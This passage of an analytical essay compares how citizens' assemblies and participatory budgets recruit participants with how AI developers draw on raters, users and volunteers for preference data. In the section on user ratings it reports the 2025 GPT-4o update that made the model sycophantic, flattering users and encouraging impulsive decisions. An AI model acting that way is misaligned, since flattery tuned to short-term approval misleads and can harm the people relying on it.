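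The effect therefore depends on who was already voting. In Rio Grande do Sul, online voting may have reduced the skew in education. In the 2014 phone survey by Mellon and colleagues, 13.9% of people who voted at polling places had a degree, compared with 17.6% of non-voters. Online voters were more likely than non-voters to have one, and including them raises the share among all voters to about 16%. Including online voters also brings voters closer to non-voters in income. Few people answered the survey, so this is only a rough guide. But in a city like Warsaw, where graduates already cast most of the votes, adding voters like these online ones would be more likely to increase the skew.

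### Changing the invitation letter in Austria

In 2023 Austria held nine one-day citizens' assemblies, one in each province, about what the country should learn from the COVID-19 pandemic. Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues, in *Representative Personalities?*, used the invitations for an experiment. The national statistics office wrote to 14,999 people aged 18 to 89, and each received one of three letters at random. The letters differed in a box on the first page:

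- "Ideas", the standard version, asked for people's ideas and proposed solutions.
- "Experience" asked about their experiences and problems.
- "Voice" stressed that people see things differently, and that it was important to hear from those who had rarely had a say.

The researchers expected "Voice" to attract the most people because it required the least of them. Some of the Belgians who declined invitations to similar events had felt unqualified, and being asked for solutions could easily put such people off.

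"Voice" attracted about 17% more acceptances than "Ideas". If 4% of people accepted the standard letter, this would raise the rate to about 4.7%. But the result is not very secure. Each province received roughly the same number of letters, so the main analysis gives more weight to people in large provinces, and "Voice" seemed to work best in Vienna, the largest. In an appendix estimate that apparently doesn't use these weights, the increase was only about 7%, which could easily be due to chance.

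The researchers also wanted to know whether the letter attracted a different kind of person. They measured locus of control, the extent to which people believe they control what happens in their lives. Participants rated statements such as "If I work hard, I will succeed" and "Fate often gets in the way of my plans" on a five-point scale, with higher scores meaning a stronger sense of control. The 316 assembly members who answered averaged 3.95, compared with 3.50 in a survey of the general population, a large difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. Some of it may reflect age, because the population survey aimed for people under 60 and older assembly members tended to score higher.

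Members who had received the "Voice" letter scored 0.13 points lower than those who had received "Ideas", or 0.18 lower after adjusting for gender and education. The new wording therefore closed about a third of the gap, though the exact size of the effect is uncertain because only about 100 members had received each letter. The result is still useful because the standard quotas on age, sex and education do not balance a panel's sense of control, and changing the wording costs almost nothing.

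The letter did not have the same effect on the education gap. Bechtold and colleagues report that "Voice" made people without a high-school diploma less likely to accept, the opposite of what they had predicted. But their model compares these people with everyone who received the standard letter, including those with a diploma. People without a diploma accepted less often overall, so the apparent effect may reflect that difference. A fairer test compares the gap between people with and without a diploma under "Voice" with the same gap across all three letters. The odds of accepting were about 2.7 times as high for people with a diploma under "Voice", and about 2.4 times as high across all three letters. The letter probably did not deter less-educated people, but there is no sign that it narrowed the gap.

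### Payment and childcare

Bechtold and colleagues' model of why people accept an invitation helps to show what payment could add. In simplified form, a person takes part if

a × (b + w) ≥ c

Here *a* is how able the person feels to contribute, *b* is how much they value what the assembly might achieve, *w* is the satisfaction they get from helping, and *c* is what they give up by going, including time and wages. The "Voice" letter is meant to raise *a*. Payment and childcare reduce *c*.

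Suppose going to an assembly costs two people €80 each, and b + w is worth €100 to both. One feels fairly able to contribute (a = 0.6), so going is worth €60 to her and a €20 payment would be enough to bring her in. The other feels much less able (a = 0.1), so going is worth only €10 to him and he would need €70. A modest payment therefore mostly attracts people who were already close to accepting.

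Whether payment and childcare reduce skew depends on what keeps people away. A mother who cannot leave her children may well come if the organisers provide childcare. A fixed payment is worth more to someone on a low income, although it may not cover a lost day's wages. People who expect an assembly to change nothing are harder to persuade. But a payment can attract people with little interest in the subject, which would help balance a panel otherwise made up mostly of enthusiasts.

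There is little evidence on payment and other incentives. Bechtold and colleagues mention earlier research in which offers such as a substantial payment or a discussion with a member of the US Congress raised participation by around 14%, but they warn that these might attract a different mix of people. *How Participatory Budgeting Can Strengthen Civil Society & Political Participation*, a research summary by members of an international board of participatory budgeting researchers, describes fisher groups in the Philippines that offered free groceries to people who came to budget meetings in low-income communities. Neither example shows whether the participants became more representative. The Brazilian lottery is also a poor guide because a small chance of a prize does not compensate anyone for a day's work.

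Payment also costs much more than rewording a letter. Austria's nine assemblies had room for up to 360 people, so paying each member €100 would cost up to €36,000. Some of that money might help more with keeping members than with recruiting them, because childcare problems can also make people drop out.

### More letters to poor areas and visits to people's homes

Organisers can also send more invitations to places where few people accept. Climate Assembly UK sent 20% of its 30,000 letters to addresses in the lowest-income postcodes, according to Lever's *Citizen assemblies and the challenges of democratic equality*. How much this favoured poor areas depends on those postcodes' share of all households. If they had a tenth of households, they would have received 3,000 letters in a proportional mailing instead of 6,000.

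The number of letters needed is the number of volunteers wanted divided by the acceptance rate. To get 20 volunteers, organisers need 500 letters if 4% of people accept and 2,000 if 1% do. Sending more letters can make up for a low acceptance rate but does not raise it. It also does not change who accepts within each area, which is why the UCL assembly's extra letters to poor areas brought in so many graduates.

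Door-to-door recruitment might do better, because a recruiter can return to the same randomly chosen address, explain the assembly and find out what someone would need in order to attend. It could reach people who throw away official letters or do not read the language well. It would also give organisers a record of why people refused, which they usually lack. The drawback is staff time. If a recruiter visits three homes an hour and one visit in ten produces a volunteer, each volunteer takes more than three hours to recruit.

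Door-to-door recruitment can reduce skew only if recruiters visit randomly chosen homes. Campaigners who choose their own streets will tend to find people who agree with them. Organisers could test the method by visiting a random half of the addresses that had not replied to a letter, then comparing the volunteers from the two halves.

### Paper ballots and votes for more residents

Marseille's first participatory budget, in 2023 and 2024, began in the city's poor northern districts, and residents voted online. Officials later saw online voting as one reason for the low turnout. For the second edition, the city added paper ballots and mobile ballot boxes, and more than 15,000 people voted, most of them in person. McDonough calls the change decisive. It probably helped, but turnout may also have risen because more people had heard of the budget, and the total does not show whether the groups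 missing from the first vote took part.

Some cities also let more people vote. South Dublin's participatory budget, like Warsaw's, is open to residents of any age or nationality. Widening eligibility can reduce skew even if turnout falls. Suppose a city has 80,000 adult citizens and 20,000 adult non-citizens, and only citizens may vote. If 2% of them do, there are 1,600 voters, all citizens. The city then lets non-citizens vote, and 1% of them do, adding 200 voters. Turnout among eligible people falls from 2% to 1.8%, but non-citizens rise from 0% to 11% of voters. They are still under-represented, because they make up 20% of adults, but by much less than before.

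Giving children the vote works the same way if they are part of the target population and make their own choices, rather than having their parents vote for them.

### Working through community groups

Many cities rely on local organisations or community workers to reach people who would not respond to an official announcement. The research summary reports that participatory budgets in the United States and Canada had higher turnout among traditionally under-represented groups when community organisations helped to design and run them. New York's citywide process, which pays such organisations to collect ballots, fits this pattern. But the correlation may have other causes. Cities that involve community groups may also have larger budgets or officials who care more about inclusion, and the summary also links larger budgets per resident to higher turnout.

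McDonough's European cases give a closer view of what organisers do, but little information about the results.

| City | What organisers did | Reported effect on participation | Reported effect on skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Dublin | Community workers promoted workshops and helped residents develop ideas | 22,000 voters in total since 2017 | None reported |
| Ghent | Neighbourhood panels, selected by lot, advised on projects | Many members were new to city activities | Panels still skewed towards highly educated people and those aged 25 to 59 |
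| Helsinki | Instructions in languages including Somali and Arabic, and a card game for developing proposals | Players felt the discussion was more equal | None reported |

Attracting new participants does not necessarily make the group representative. Ghent brought in many residents who had never taken part in the city's activities before, but they were still disproportionately well educated.

The South Dublin account comes from nine politicians and council officials, not from residents. McDonough struggled to recruit people from marginalised groups for interviews, as the cities did for the votes. The officials thought that community networks were stronger in affluent areas, and that disadvantaged people living there were more likely to take part than those in poor areas. Outreach through existing groups could therefore miss the neighbourhoods that need it most. South Dublin's community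 workers can help where such groups are weak, but they need time to build trust, and officials said that long delays to winning projects could damage that trust.

### Whether outreach lets organisers choose their electorate

Targeted outreach gives organisers a way to influence the result. In the earlier library vote, supporters won by 1,140 votes to 860. Officials who opposed the library could have sent canvassers only to streets where most people agreed with them, and 300 extra votes against it would have reversed the result. The canvassers would not have needed to change anyone's mind or even mention the library. Peixoto and colleagues found that their general reminders had no detectable effect on the outcome, but they expect that a campaign aimed at its own supporters, or at particular demographic groups, would shift it.

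Supporters of outreach can reply that organisers influence who votes with or without it. An online ballot in one language and an evening meeting without childcare each favour some residents over others. Lever makes a similar point about citizens' assemblies, where organisers who select people at random still have to decide which characteristics the panel should match. If a city does no outreach, its existing rules and the best-organised campaigners shape who votes.

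This reply justifies outreach to people because they are under-represented, not because of how they are likely to vote. But if renters rarely vote and usually oppose the library, outreach to them will hurt the library's chances whatever the organisers intend. The outreach makes the voters more representative as long as renters remain below their share of the population and those who respond are typical of renters. Once renters exceed their share, further outreach creates a new skew. New York may have passed that point for Black residents, who appear to be over-represented among its budget voters. A city might want this so that more money goes to people it has neglected, but it should then defend the policy as redistribution, not as a way to make the voters representative.

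Organisers can make abuse harder by choosing target groups from past turnout figures, publishing the choice before they know which projects are on the ballot, and using the same neutral message everywhere. The choice of partners is harder to control. Officials in South Dublin described activists who claimed to speak for a whole community. If a city pays a tenants' association to reach renters, the association may mostly bring in its own members. The number of renters taking part will then look right even if their opinions differ from those of other renters.

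## Who supplies the feedback used to train AI models

A city can have some influence over who votes by choosing where to send canvassers. An AI company has much more influence over its feedback pool, the people whose judgments enter a model's preference data, because it can choose which raters to hire. It can also collect ratings from its users, use judgments that volunteers have published, or recruit a sample balanced to resemble the public.

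| Source of feedback | Who decides who takes part | What the developer knows about them | How much one person can contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired raters | The company or its contractor, which tests applicants | Whatever it asks, though it rarely publishes the answers | Often more than a thousand comparisons |
| Users | The company decides when to ask, and users decide whether to answer | Probably little beyond their account details | More the more they use the product |
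| Volunteers in open projects | The volunteers themselves | Only what they choose to report | As much as they have time for |
| Recruited samples | Researchers, who look for people to fit set proportions | Age, gender and other characteristics used for balancing | Usually a few dozen comparisons |

### Hired raters

In 2022 OpenAI used about 40 hired raters to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) collects what OpenAI and other developers had published about such workers. OpenAI found its raters through Upwork, a website for freelance work, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. Men and women were about equally represented, but 75% of the raters were under 35 and 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. About 53% were Southeast Asian and 17% were American. OpenAI's researchers said the group did not reflect the full range of people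 who would use their models or be affected by them, as *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) notes.

Applicants also had to pass a test, in which OpenAI favoured people who agreed with its researchers about which content was sensitive and which responses were better. A test like this removes careless applicants, but it can also remove careful ones who hold different views. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants share the researchers' idea of what is offensive and 40 do not. If half of those who agree pass and a tenth of those who disagree do, the company hires 30 people who agree and 4 who disagree, so dissenters fall from 40% of applicants to about 12% of raters. It would be hard for the organisers of a citizens' assembly to defend choosing members this way.

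Each InstructGPT rater had a great deal of influence. The training data covered about 51,000 prompts. If the 40 raters divided them equally, each handled about 1,275. They ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and ranking four produces six comparisons, so each rater would have made at least 7,600 comparisons. OpenAI's customers, who were already experimenting with its models, also had influence because they supplied roughly 41,000 of the prompts.

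Anthropic took a looser approach in 2022. It hired mainly US workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk and looked for those who produced the most work, without checking whether they agreed with its researchers. It largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, hoping for more varied judgments. But about 68% of the raters were White, and more than 70% had a degree.

Chalkidis puts early workforces at 30 to 40 people. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) count 115 annotators for the 169,352 comparisons in Anthropic's published preference data (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). The demographic figures may therefore describe only a core group.

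The comparisons may also have been distributed very unevenly around the average of about 1,470 per person. If 20 of the 115 raters had made 80% of the comparisons, the data would reflect the range of opinion of only about 31 people contributing equally. This estimate uses the effective sample size formula for weighted votes, with each rater's share of the comparisons as their weight. Outsiders cannot calculate the real figure because Anthropic's published data does not identify individual raters.

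A small group's judgments can also spread from one company to another. Meta trained the reward models for Llama 2, released in 2023, on about 1.4 million of its own comparisons, along with Anthropic's published data and other public datasets. Anthropic's American raters therefore had some influence on a competitor's model, although Meta's own dataset was much larger.

### What developers have disclosed about their raters

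These early projects are history, and they remain the best-documented ones. Chalkidis examined documents on six families of models from five companies, up to August 2025, and found that disclosure had become much thinner:

- OpenAI published no further details about how it chose its raters, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.
- Anthropic said, in its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4, that it used several outside platforms to hire and manage data workers.
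- Google said it had considered diversity in gender, age, race and ethnicity for some of the data behind its Gemini models, but not whether this included preference data. It disclosed nothing about the raters for its Gemma models.
- Meta described tests of reading, writing and understanding of its guidelines for Llama 2 workers, but not how many people it hired or who they were.
- Alibaba disclosed nothing about how it recruited raters for its Qwen models.

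Trade secrecy is one likely reason. Chalkidis also suggests that developers had less to say because they were focusing on reasoning and other new abilities, and because AI systems were taking over some of the raters' work. The documents for GPT-5 and Claude 4 do not explain whether or how the companies used human judgments in training. If training now depends less on human raters, any skew among them also matters less, but outsiders cannot tell how much less.

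Today's raters may not resemble those of 2022. Chalkidis cites news reports that companies have outsourced much of this work to poorer countries. That workforce might be less American and less wealthy than the early groups but still differ from the people who use the models.

Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, compare collecting preference data to running a survey. They recommend that developers define a target population, fill quotas for different groups, and record raters' backgrounds so that researchers can weight the answers later. They also want developers to publish each person's judgment. Nvidia originally published only the average of five people's ratings in its HelpSteer2 dataset, and later released the individual ratings. An average can hide disagreement, since the ratings 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 both average 3.

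### Ratings from ordinary users

Users seem a more natural source of feedback than hired raters, since they are the people the model is supposed to help. ChatGPT's users can give a response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the site occasionally shows them two responses to the same question so they can pick the one they prefer. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that users are often the best judges of answers to their own questions, which may concern subjects a hired rater knows nothing about. But nobody pays users to judge carefully or requires them to be consistent.

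Asking users to compare responses is an open call within a product. Even if every user were equally willing to answer, frequent users would supply more of the feedback. If the site asks for a comparison after the same small fraction of responses for everyone, someone who asks 50 questions a day will get 350 times as many requests as someone who asks one a week. People who stopped using the product because they disliked its answers will get none.

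User ratings also leave out people who are affected by a model without using it. Ziems and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a language model to write up notes. The patient has an interest in whether the notes are right, but only the doctor can rate them.

OpenAI found in April 2025 that user ratings could make a model worse, when an update made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

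OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the GPT-4o update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback can favour agreeable responses, so it probably made the problem worse. This was an early assessment, and the company also suspected other parts of the update, including changes to how the model used memory of past conversations. In its first statement, which a user copied to OpenAI's forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

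Before the release, OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users. It looked at their clicks, their choices between pairs of responses and how they used the product. These users seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers felt it was slightly off. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

The episode is weak evidence that the users who clicked were unrepresentative. A representative sample asked for an immediate reaction could have favoured the same responses, because people may enjoy flattery when they read it and regret acting on it later. OpenAI's account omits what share of users rate responses, who they are, and how heavily their ratings counted in training. Without that information, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the problem came from who clicked and how much from what a click measures.

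One of OpenAI's planned remedies was an optional early testing phase for users interested in giving feedback. This might catch problems sooner, but the testers would be another self-selected group.

#### Filtering out careless users

Cai and Li propose a way to discard careless ratings. The company shows users responses from two models, one of them known to be better, and sees how often each user picks the better model. They assume that

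chance of picking the better model = 1/2 + attentiveness × (share who prefer it − 1/2)

Attentiveness ranges from 0, for a user who picks at random, to 1. If 70% of people prefer the better model's responses, a fully attentive user picks them 70% of the time, a half-attentive user 60%, and a user who picks at random 50%. The company estimates each user's attentiveness from their past choices and trains only on the ratings of users with high estimates.

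The method could discard ratings from people with unusual tastes as well as from careless users. Someone who reads every response closely but likes the two models equally will pick each half the time, just like someone who clicks at random. In their main analysis, Cai and Li assume that all users would favour the better model at the same rate. They suggest dividing users into clusters if this assumption does not hold. If a company skipped that step, and people in one country liked the supposedly weaker model's style, the filter would remove their ratings more often than other people's.

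### Volunteers and forum votes

In OpenAssistant, an open project to build a chatbot, more than 13,000 volunteers wrote prompts and responses and rated one another's work. OpenAssistant released its dataset in 2023. The project attracted far more people than OpenAI had hired for InstructGPT, but the volunteers who answered a survey about themselves were overwhelmingly young men. Zhang and colleagues call the group unrepresentative and note that the data is mostly in English and Spanish.

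Other people have supplied feedback without meaning to. On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, readers vote for the answers they find useful. Developers can treat an answer with more votes as the preferred one, which gives them millions of free comparisons. Anthropic trained its 2022 reward models on data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before training them on comparisons from its hired raters, and Meta used Stack Exchange data for Llama 2. The voters were helping other readers of the site, and the developers had no say in who voted.

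### PRISM and Community Alignment

Two research datasets come closer to the methods of an opinion poll. PRISM collected preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries, who talked to 21 language models and judged the responses. Researchers at Meta built the other, Community Alignment, with 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Zhang and colleagues, who created Community Alignment, compare both with Anthropic's 2022 data:

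| | Anthropic's 2022 data | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons per person | About 1,470 (average) | 19 (median) | 67 (median) |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| People in groups balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | None | 473, in the US and UK | 2,215, in all five countries |

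The two newer datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, spread the work over many more people, so no individual has much influence on the data. But only about a third of PRISM's participants and three-fifths of Community Alignment's belong to the balanced groups. PRISM is also less inclusive than its 75 countries suggest, since 99% of its comparisons are in English.

Meta recruited the Community Alignment annotators through a data-labelling platform and paid them between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. They had to complete training and pass attention checks. People who sign up for such work may differ from the wider population even if they match it in age, gender and ethnicity, and Zhang and colleagues are careful to call the groups "balanced" instead of "representative".

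The Community Alignment paper uses "representative" only for a separate survey, which other papers sometimes confuse with the dataset. For that survey, the polling company YouGov recruited about 15,000 people in the same five countries, matched to each country's population by age, gender, education and region, and by race in the United States. Each person saw 20 prompts from a set of 60 and chose among four responses, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values. The survey measured how much people's preferences vary. Its participants did not supply the dataset's 233,319 comparisons, so describing Community Alignment as the preferences of 15,000 representative people would overstate both how many people contributed and how well the dataset reflects the public.

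Even a representative group of raters can choose only from the responses they are shown, much as budget voters can choose only from the projects on the ballot. Zhang and colleagues examined sets of four responses that a language model had produced in the usual way. On average, only 15% of the sets included a response reflecting traditional values, such as an appeal to religious faith, so a rater who wanted one usually could not choose it. When the researchers asked a model to write four responses representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. They used this method to produce most of the opening responses in Community Alignment.

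Anyone can download Community Alignment, but companies may not train their main products on it. As of August 2025, Chalkidis found no sign that the major developers had applied ideas like those behind the dataset.

### Asking the public and asking users

AI companies have also asked people what rules a model should follow. The answers affect training less directly than preference data does, because the company decides what to do with them.

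The roughly 1,000 American adults in Anthropic's 2023 Polis exercise could not represent Claude's users in other countries, even if they closely matched the US population.

In 2025, OpenAI asked a wider group of about 1,000 people to rank responses to sensitive prompts, so that it could compare their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States. Each participant judged between 5 and 20 prompts, so the most active could judge four times as many as the least active.

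That leaves an average of about 37 people for each of the other 18 countries. Even if those 37 had been a random sample, the margin of error would have been about 16 percentage points, too wide to judge opinion in any one country with much precision. Participants could explain their choices in their own language but had to read English, which probably favoured people with more education in countries such as Chile and Japan. OpenAI acknowledged that the English requirement and its other criteria had introduced selection bias, and that 1,000 people was a small sample of the world, but it did not say how it had recruited the participants.

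The exercise also suggests that raters' influence can outlast their work. OpenAI used an AI model to judge which responses best fitted the Model Spec, and warned that the model's earlier training on human preferences had probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. AI systems that replace human raters may carry over some of the skew in the human judgments they learned from.

In December 2025, Anthropic questioned its own users on a much larger scale, using an AI system to interview almost 81,000 of them. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports participants from 159 countries, speaking 70 languages. A group this large and varied is likely to mention hopes and problems that 1,000 people would miss. But the participants all used Claude and agreed to be interviewed, so the results cannot show how common any view is among people who avoid AI, or even among Claude's users. Anthropic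 says the findings help shape how it builds Claude, but it does not say how much weight it gives them.

Anthropic launched a recurring survey of Claude users about AI and the economy in April 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). It has also run a separate survey of Americans in general, which can include people who have never used Claude.

As of 2026, Anthropic's interview tool runs on Claude's free plan and two paid plans for individuals, but not on the version for workplaces or for customers who build Claude into their own software, according to the company's privacy notice. People who use Claude only through their employer therefore cannot take part. Anthropic collects account data along with the answers. It could use this data to compare participants with other users, for example by country or type of plan, and publish the differences.

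## Whether AI feedback is less representative than civic participation

Budget votes, Polis conversations and citizens' assemblies all hear from a small and often unusual part of the public. The argument that AI feedback is less representative still has five premises:

1. Nobody has agreed whose views the feedback should reflect, whereas a city's vote is meant to reflect the views of its residents.
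2. A far smaller share of the people affected takes part.
3. Developers rarely record who the raters are.
4. Developers seldom use the corrections that civic organisers use.
5. A few people can supply most of the feedback, and the resulting model reaches every user.

Some of these could be true without making the feedback any less representative.

### The target population

A city holding a budget vote can usually say whose views the vote should reflect, because its residents live within a fixed boundary. A widely used AI model has no such boundary. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) cites an estimate that AI gained 1.2 billion consumer users in three years. A model's target population could be all its users, only the paying ones, or everyone it affects, including patients whose doctors use it.

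Calculating a skew requires choosing a target population. Suppose all of a company's raters are American. If the target is US adults, the raters have no skew in nationality. If the target is the company's users, and a fifth of them live in the United States, the same raters have a skew of 80 percentage points.

A company could, however, choose a target population and publish it. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) used US adults as the target for an experiment on rater selection. A company also has account records for its users, while organisers of citizens' assemblies in Britain and the United States have to write to random addresses. Civic processes also involve debatable choices about whom to include. New York lets children vote on its citywide budget from the age of 11, and Warren County's Polis conversation was open to people who worked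 there but lived elsewhere. For a model built for a single hospital, the target population might be as clear as a city's.

Account records help outsiders only if companies publish something about their users, and most publish little. Wan and colleagues scored the transparency of 13 companies on a 100-point scale and found an average of about 40 in 2025, down from 58 in 2024. Some of the fall may be due to changes in the scoring criteria and in which companies were covered. How people use the models was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Residents can read a city's eligibility rules and argue about them, but users of a general-purpose model usually have no statement of whose preferences it is supposed to reflect.

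### The share of people taking part

PRISM had 1,500 participants, or one for every 800,000 of those 1.2 billion users. Boston's budget vote had the lowest turnout of the eight compared earlier, at about one resident in 140.

But Meng's identity implies that a low participation rate does not increase the error if the ratio between the two sides' participation rates stays the same. If people who like long answers are one and a half times as likely as others to become raters, they will be as over-represented among 15 million raters as among 1,500.

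The number of raters affects random error. For a random sample of 1,500 people, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, which is precise enough for most purposes. For a random sample of 40, roughly the number of raters OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, it is about 15 points.

Hiring can also produce more extreme differences in participation than an open vote usually does. If a company hires only English speakers in three countries, everyone else's participation rate is zero. Hiring ten times as many people under the same rules would not change that, because the rules would still exclude everyone else.

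### Records of who took part

Researchers often don't report who their raters were. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, examined 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025, which described 2,667 tasks done by people, such as labelling texts or rating a model's output. They used a language model to extract the details, after checking that it agreed with verified answers about as well as two people agreed with each other.

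The papers frequently reported how researchers had recruited people and how much work those people did. They often omitted people's social and demographic background, pay and training, especially when they evaluated models. Reporting improved over the period but remained uneven. These are academic papers, so they are only indirect evidence about companies' training data. Sana and colleagues note that few public preference datasets include demographic information as detailed as PRISM's.

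Civic organisers often lack this information too. The organisers of the Klimarat's Polis conversations in Austria collected no demographic data, and Somerville deliberately kept its voter survey separate from the ballots, so AI developers do no worse than these two in this respect.

Demographic information missing from an anonymous Polis conversation was never collected, so nobody can recover it. An AI company or its contractor, by contrast, pays its raters, presumably knows at least which country they live in, and could ask them for other details. Outsiders can compare a city's turnout by district with the census, as with the Bronx and Manhattan in New York, but they have no comparable figures for most preference data.

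Privacy is a reasonable concern, and Sana and colleagues warn about the misuse of demographic data in training. A company could publish totals by country and age instead of individual records. These totals would reveal very little about any one person if there were thousands of raters, but might identify someone if there were only 40.

### Whether developers correct the skew

Citizens' assemblies routinely use quotas, but budget votes rarely correct for anything except geography, and no city appears to have weighted binding ballots by age or income. A developer that ignores the make-up of its raters therefore does less to correct for who takes part than an assembly's organisers do, but not much less than a typical city.

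Developers are better placed than cities to correct for unrepresentative participation. A developer can stop hiring raters from a group once it has enough of them, whereas a city cannot turn away homeowners because too many have voted. A developer can also give one rater's judgments extra weight without taking away anyone's right to an equal vote.

Quotas are affordable as well. For the HUMAINE project, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain across 22 groups, each defined by country plus one of age, ethnicity or political affiliation. They paid £9 an hour for a task that typically took 15 minutes. The total, about £53,000 before the recruitment platform's fees, is trivial for a large AI company.

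This makes an unrepresentative pool of annotators harder to excuse, but it does not make existing pools representative. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted it against applicants for InstructGPT annotation work if they agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time.

Instead of recruiting people from a missing group, a laboratory might tell an AI judge to answer from that group's viewpoint. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that this works. AI judges gave texts an average politeness rating of 0.38, compared with 0.58 from people. Telling a judge to adopt a demographic profile tended to raise its ratings, which brought them closer to the group's. But only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction in which the group differed from people in general. Most of the improvement came from correcting the judges' general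 tendency to rate politeness too low. The judges' offensiveness ratings either started too high or became too high with a profile, and the more a profile raised them, the worse they matched the group's.

Quotas also have limited value if the responses people choose from are too similar. Zhang and colleagues tried to train models to favour traditional values using the responses in PRISM, but four standard methods had little success because few of those responses expressed such values.

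### Heavy contributors and the reach of a model

Each resident gets one ballot in a budget vote, and each member has one seat in an assembly, but a hired rater's influence usually depends on how much work they do.

Civic systems have the same problem. Some people in Polis conversations vote on far more statements than others, and most people who spoke at California council meetings had spoken at other meetings too. AI developers can easily correct for this by dividing the weight of each comparison by the number of comparisons its rater supplied. But they need data that shows which comparisons came from the same person, and Anthropic's published 2022 data does not.

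A more serious difference is that unrepresentative voters in Warsaw affect only Warsaw, while a model trained on unrepresentative feedback may give similar advice to people in most countries.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, measured how uniform such advice is. They used 2,262 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a manager afraid of layoffs should admit it to an equally frightened team. Ten people chose the better of two actions in each dilemma, and the researchers asked 25 language models for advice on the same dilemmas. Even where people divided evenly, repeated answers from one model agreed more than 90% of the time on average. When the researchers compared one answer from each of ten models of different families, agreement never fell below 83%, so a user who switched assistants would seldom get the opposite advice.

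The researchers told the models to commit to one action, so ordinary answers may be more balanced. The uniformity also does not prove that the raters were unrepresentative. If 55% of a perfectly representative group preferred one action, a model trained to give the highest-scoring answer might still recommend it to nearly everyone. Better recruitment would help identify the majority's choice, but it would not by itself make the model sometimes answer as the other 45% would.

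### Whether a different group of raters would give different answers

Who gives feedback matters only if other raters would have judged differently. HUMAINE provides some of the best evidence that they would. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, and said which was better. Petrova and colleagues then ranked 28 models, weighting the results to match census data.

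A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Older people declared a tie in 12.5% of comparisons, compared with 9.7% for the youngest group.

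These differences in rank probably overstate how much people disagree, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. The researchers work for Prolific, which recruited the participants and benefits if developers believe they need demographically balanced samples. They have released the data, so others can check the result.

Taubenfeld and colleagues found much smaller differences. Their 550 raters lived mostly in the United States and Britain. Each dilemma offered one action that displayed a trait, such as empathy, and one that did not. The table shows how often each group favoured the action that displayed the trait.

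| Trait | US | England | Aged 18–34 | Aged 55+ | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 49% | 49% | 51% | 48% | 49% | 49% |
| Emotion regulation | 46% | 50% | 48% | 51% | 47% | 48% |
| Empathy | 42% | 42% | 47% | 42% | 41% | 43% |
| Impulsiveness | 41% | 43% | 43% | 41% | 42% | 42% |

The widest gap in the table is 5 points, between the youngest and oldest raters on empathy. From these figures alone, it might seem to matter little who the raters are.

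Both findings can be right, partly because the percentages in the table are averages over hundreds of dilemmas. Suppose 80% of younger people would lend money to an unreliable friend and 20% would let a difficult relative move in, while the figures for older people are reversed. Both groups would choose the empathetic action 50% of the time on average, yet they would differ by 60 points on each question. With only ten raters per dilemma, the study could not reliably detect such disagreements.

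The studies also asked about different things. Two people may agree that an employee should confront a colleague who is spreading lies, but one may want that advice in a single sentence and the other in a friendly page of explanation. HUMAINE's participants judged whole conversations, including their style. When models are closely matched, a small difference in taste can change their ranking. If ten models have win rates spread evenly between 50% and 55%, a 2-point change in one model's win rate could move it past three others.

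Averages are less useful for training because a reward model learns from individual comparisons. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained separate models on different groups' ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating rather than the size of the difference on the scale.

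The resulting models differed too, though by less than these percentages might suggest:

| Ratings used for training | Compared with ratings from | Quality measured | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | Conservatives | Emotional awareness | 5.0 points |
| White participants | Black participants | Emotional awareness | 4.7 points |
| Women | Men | Toxicity | 3.4 points |

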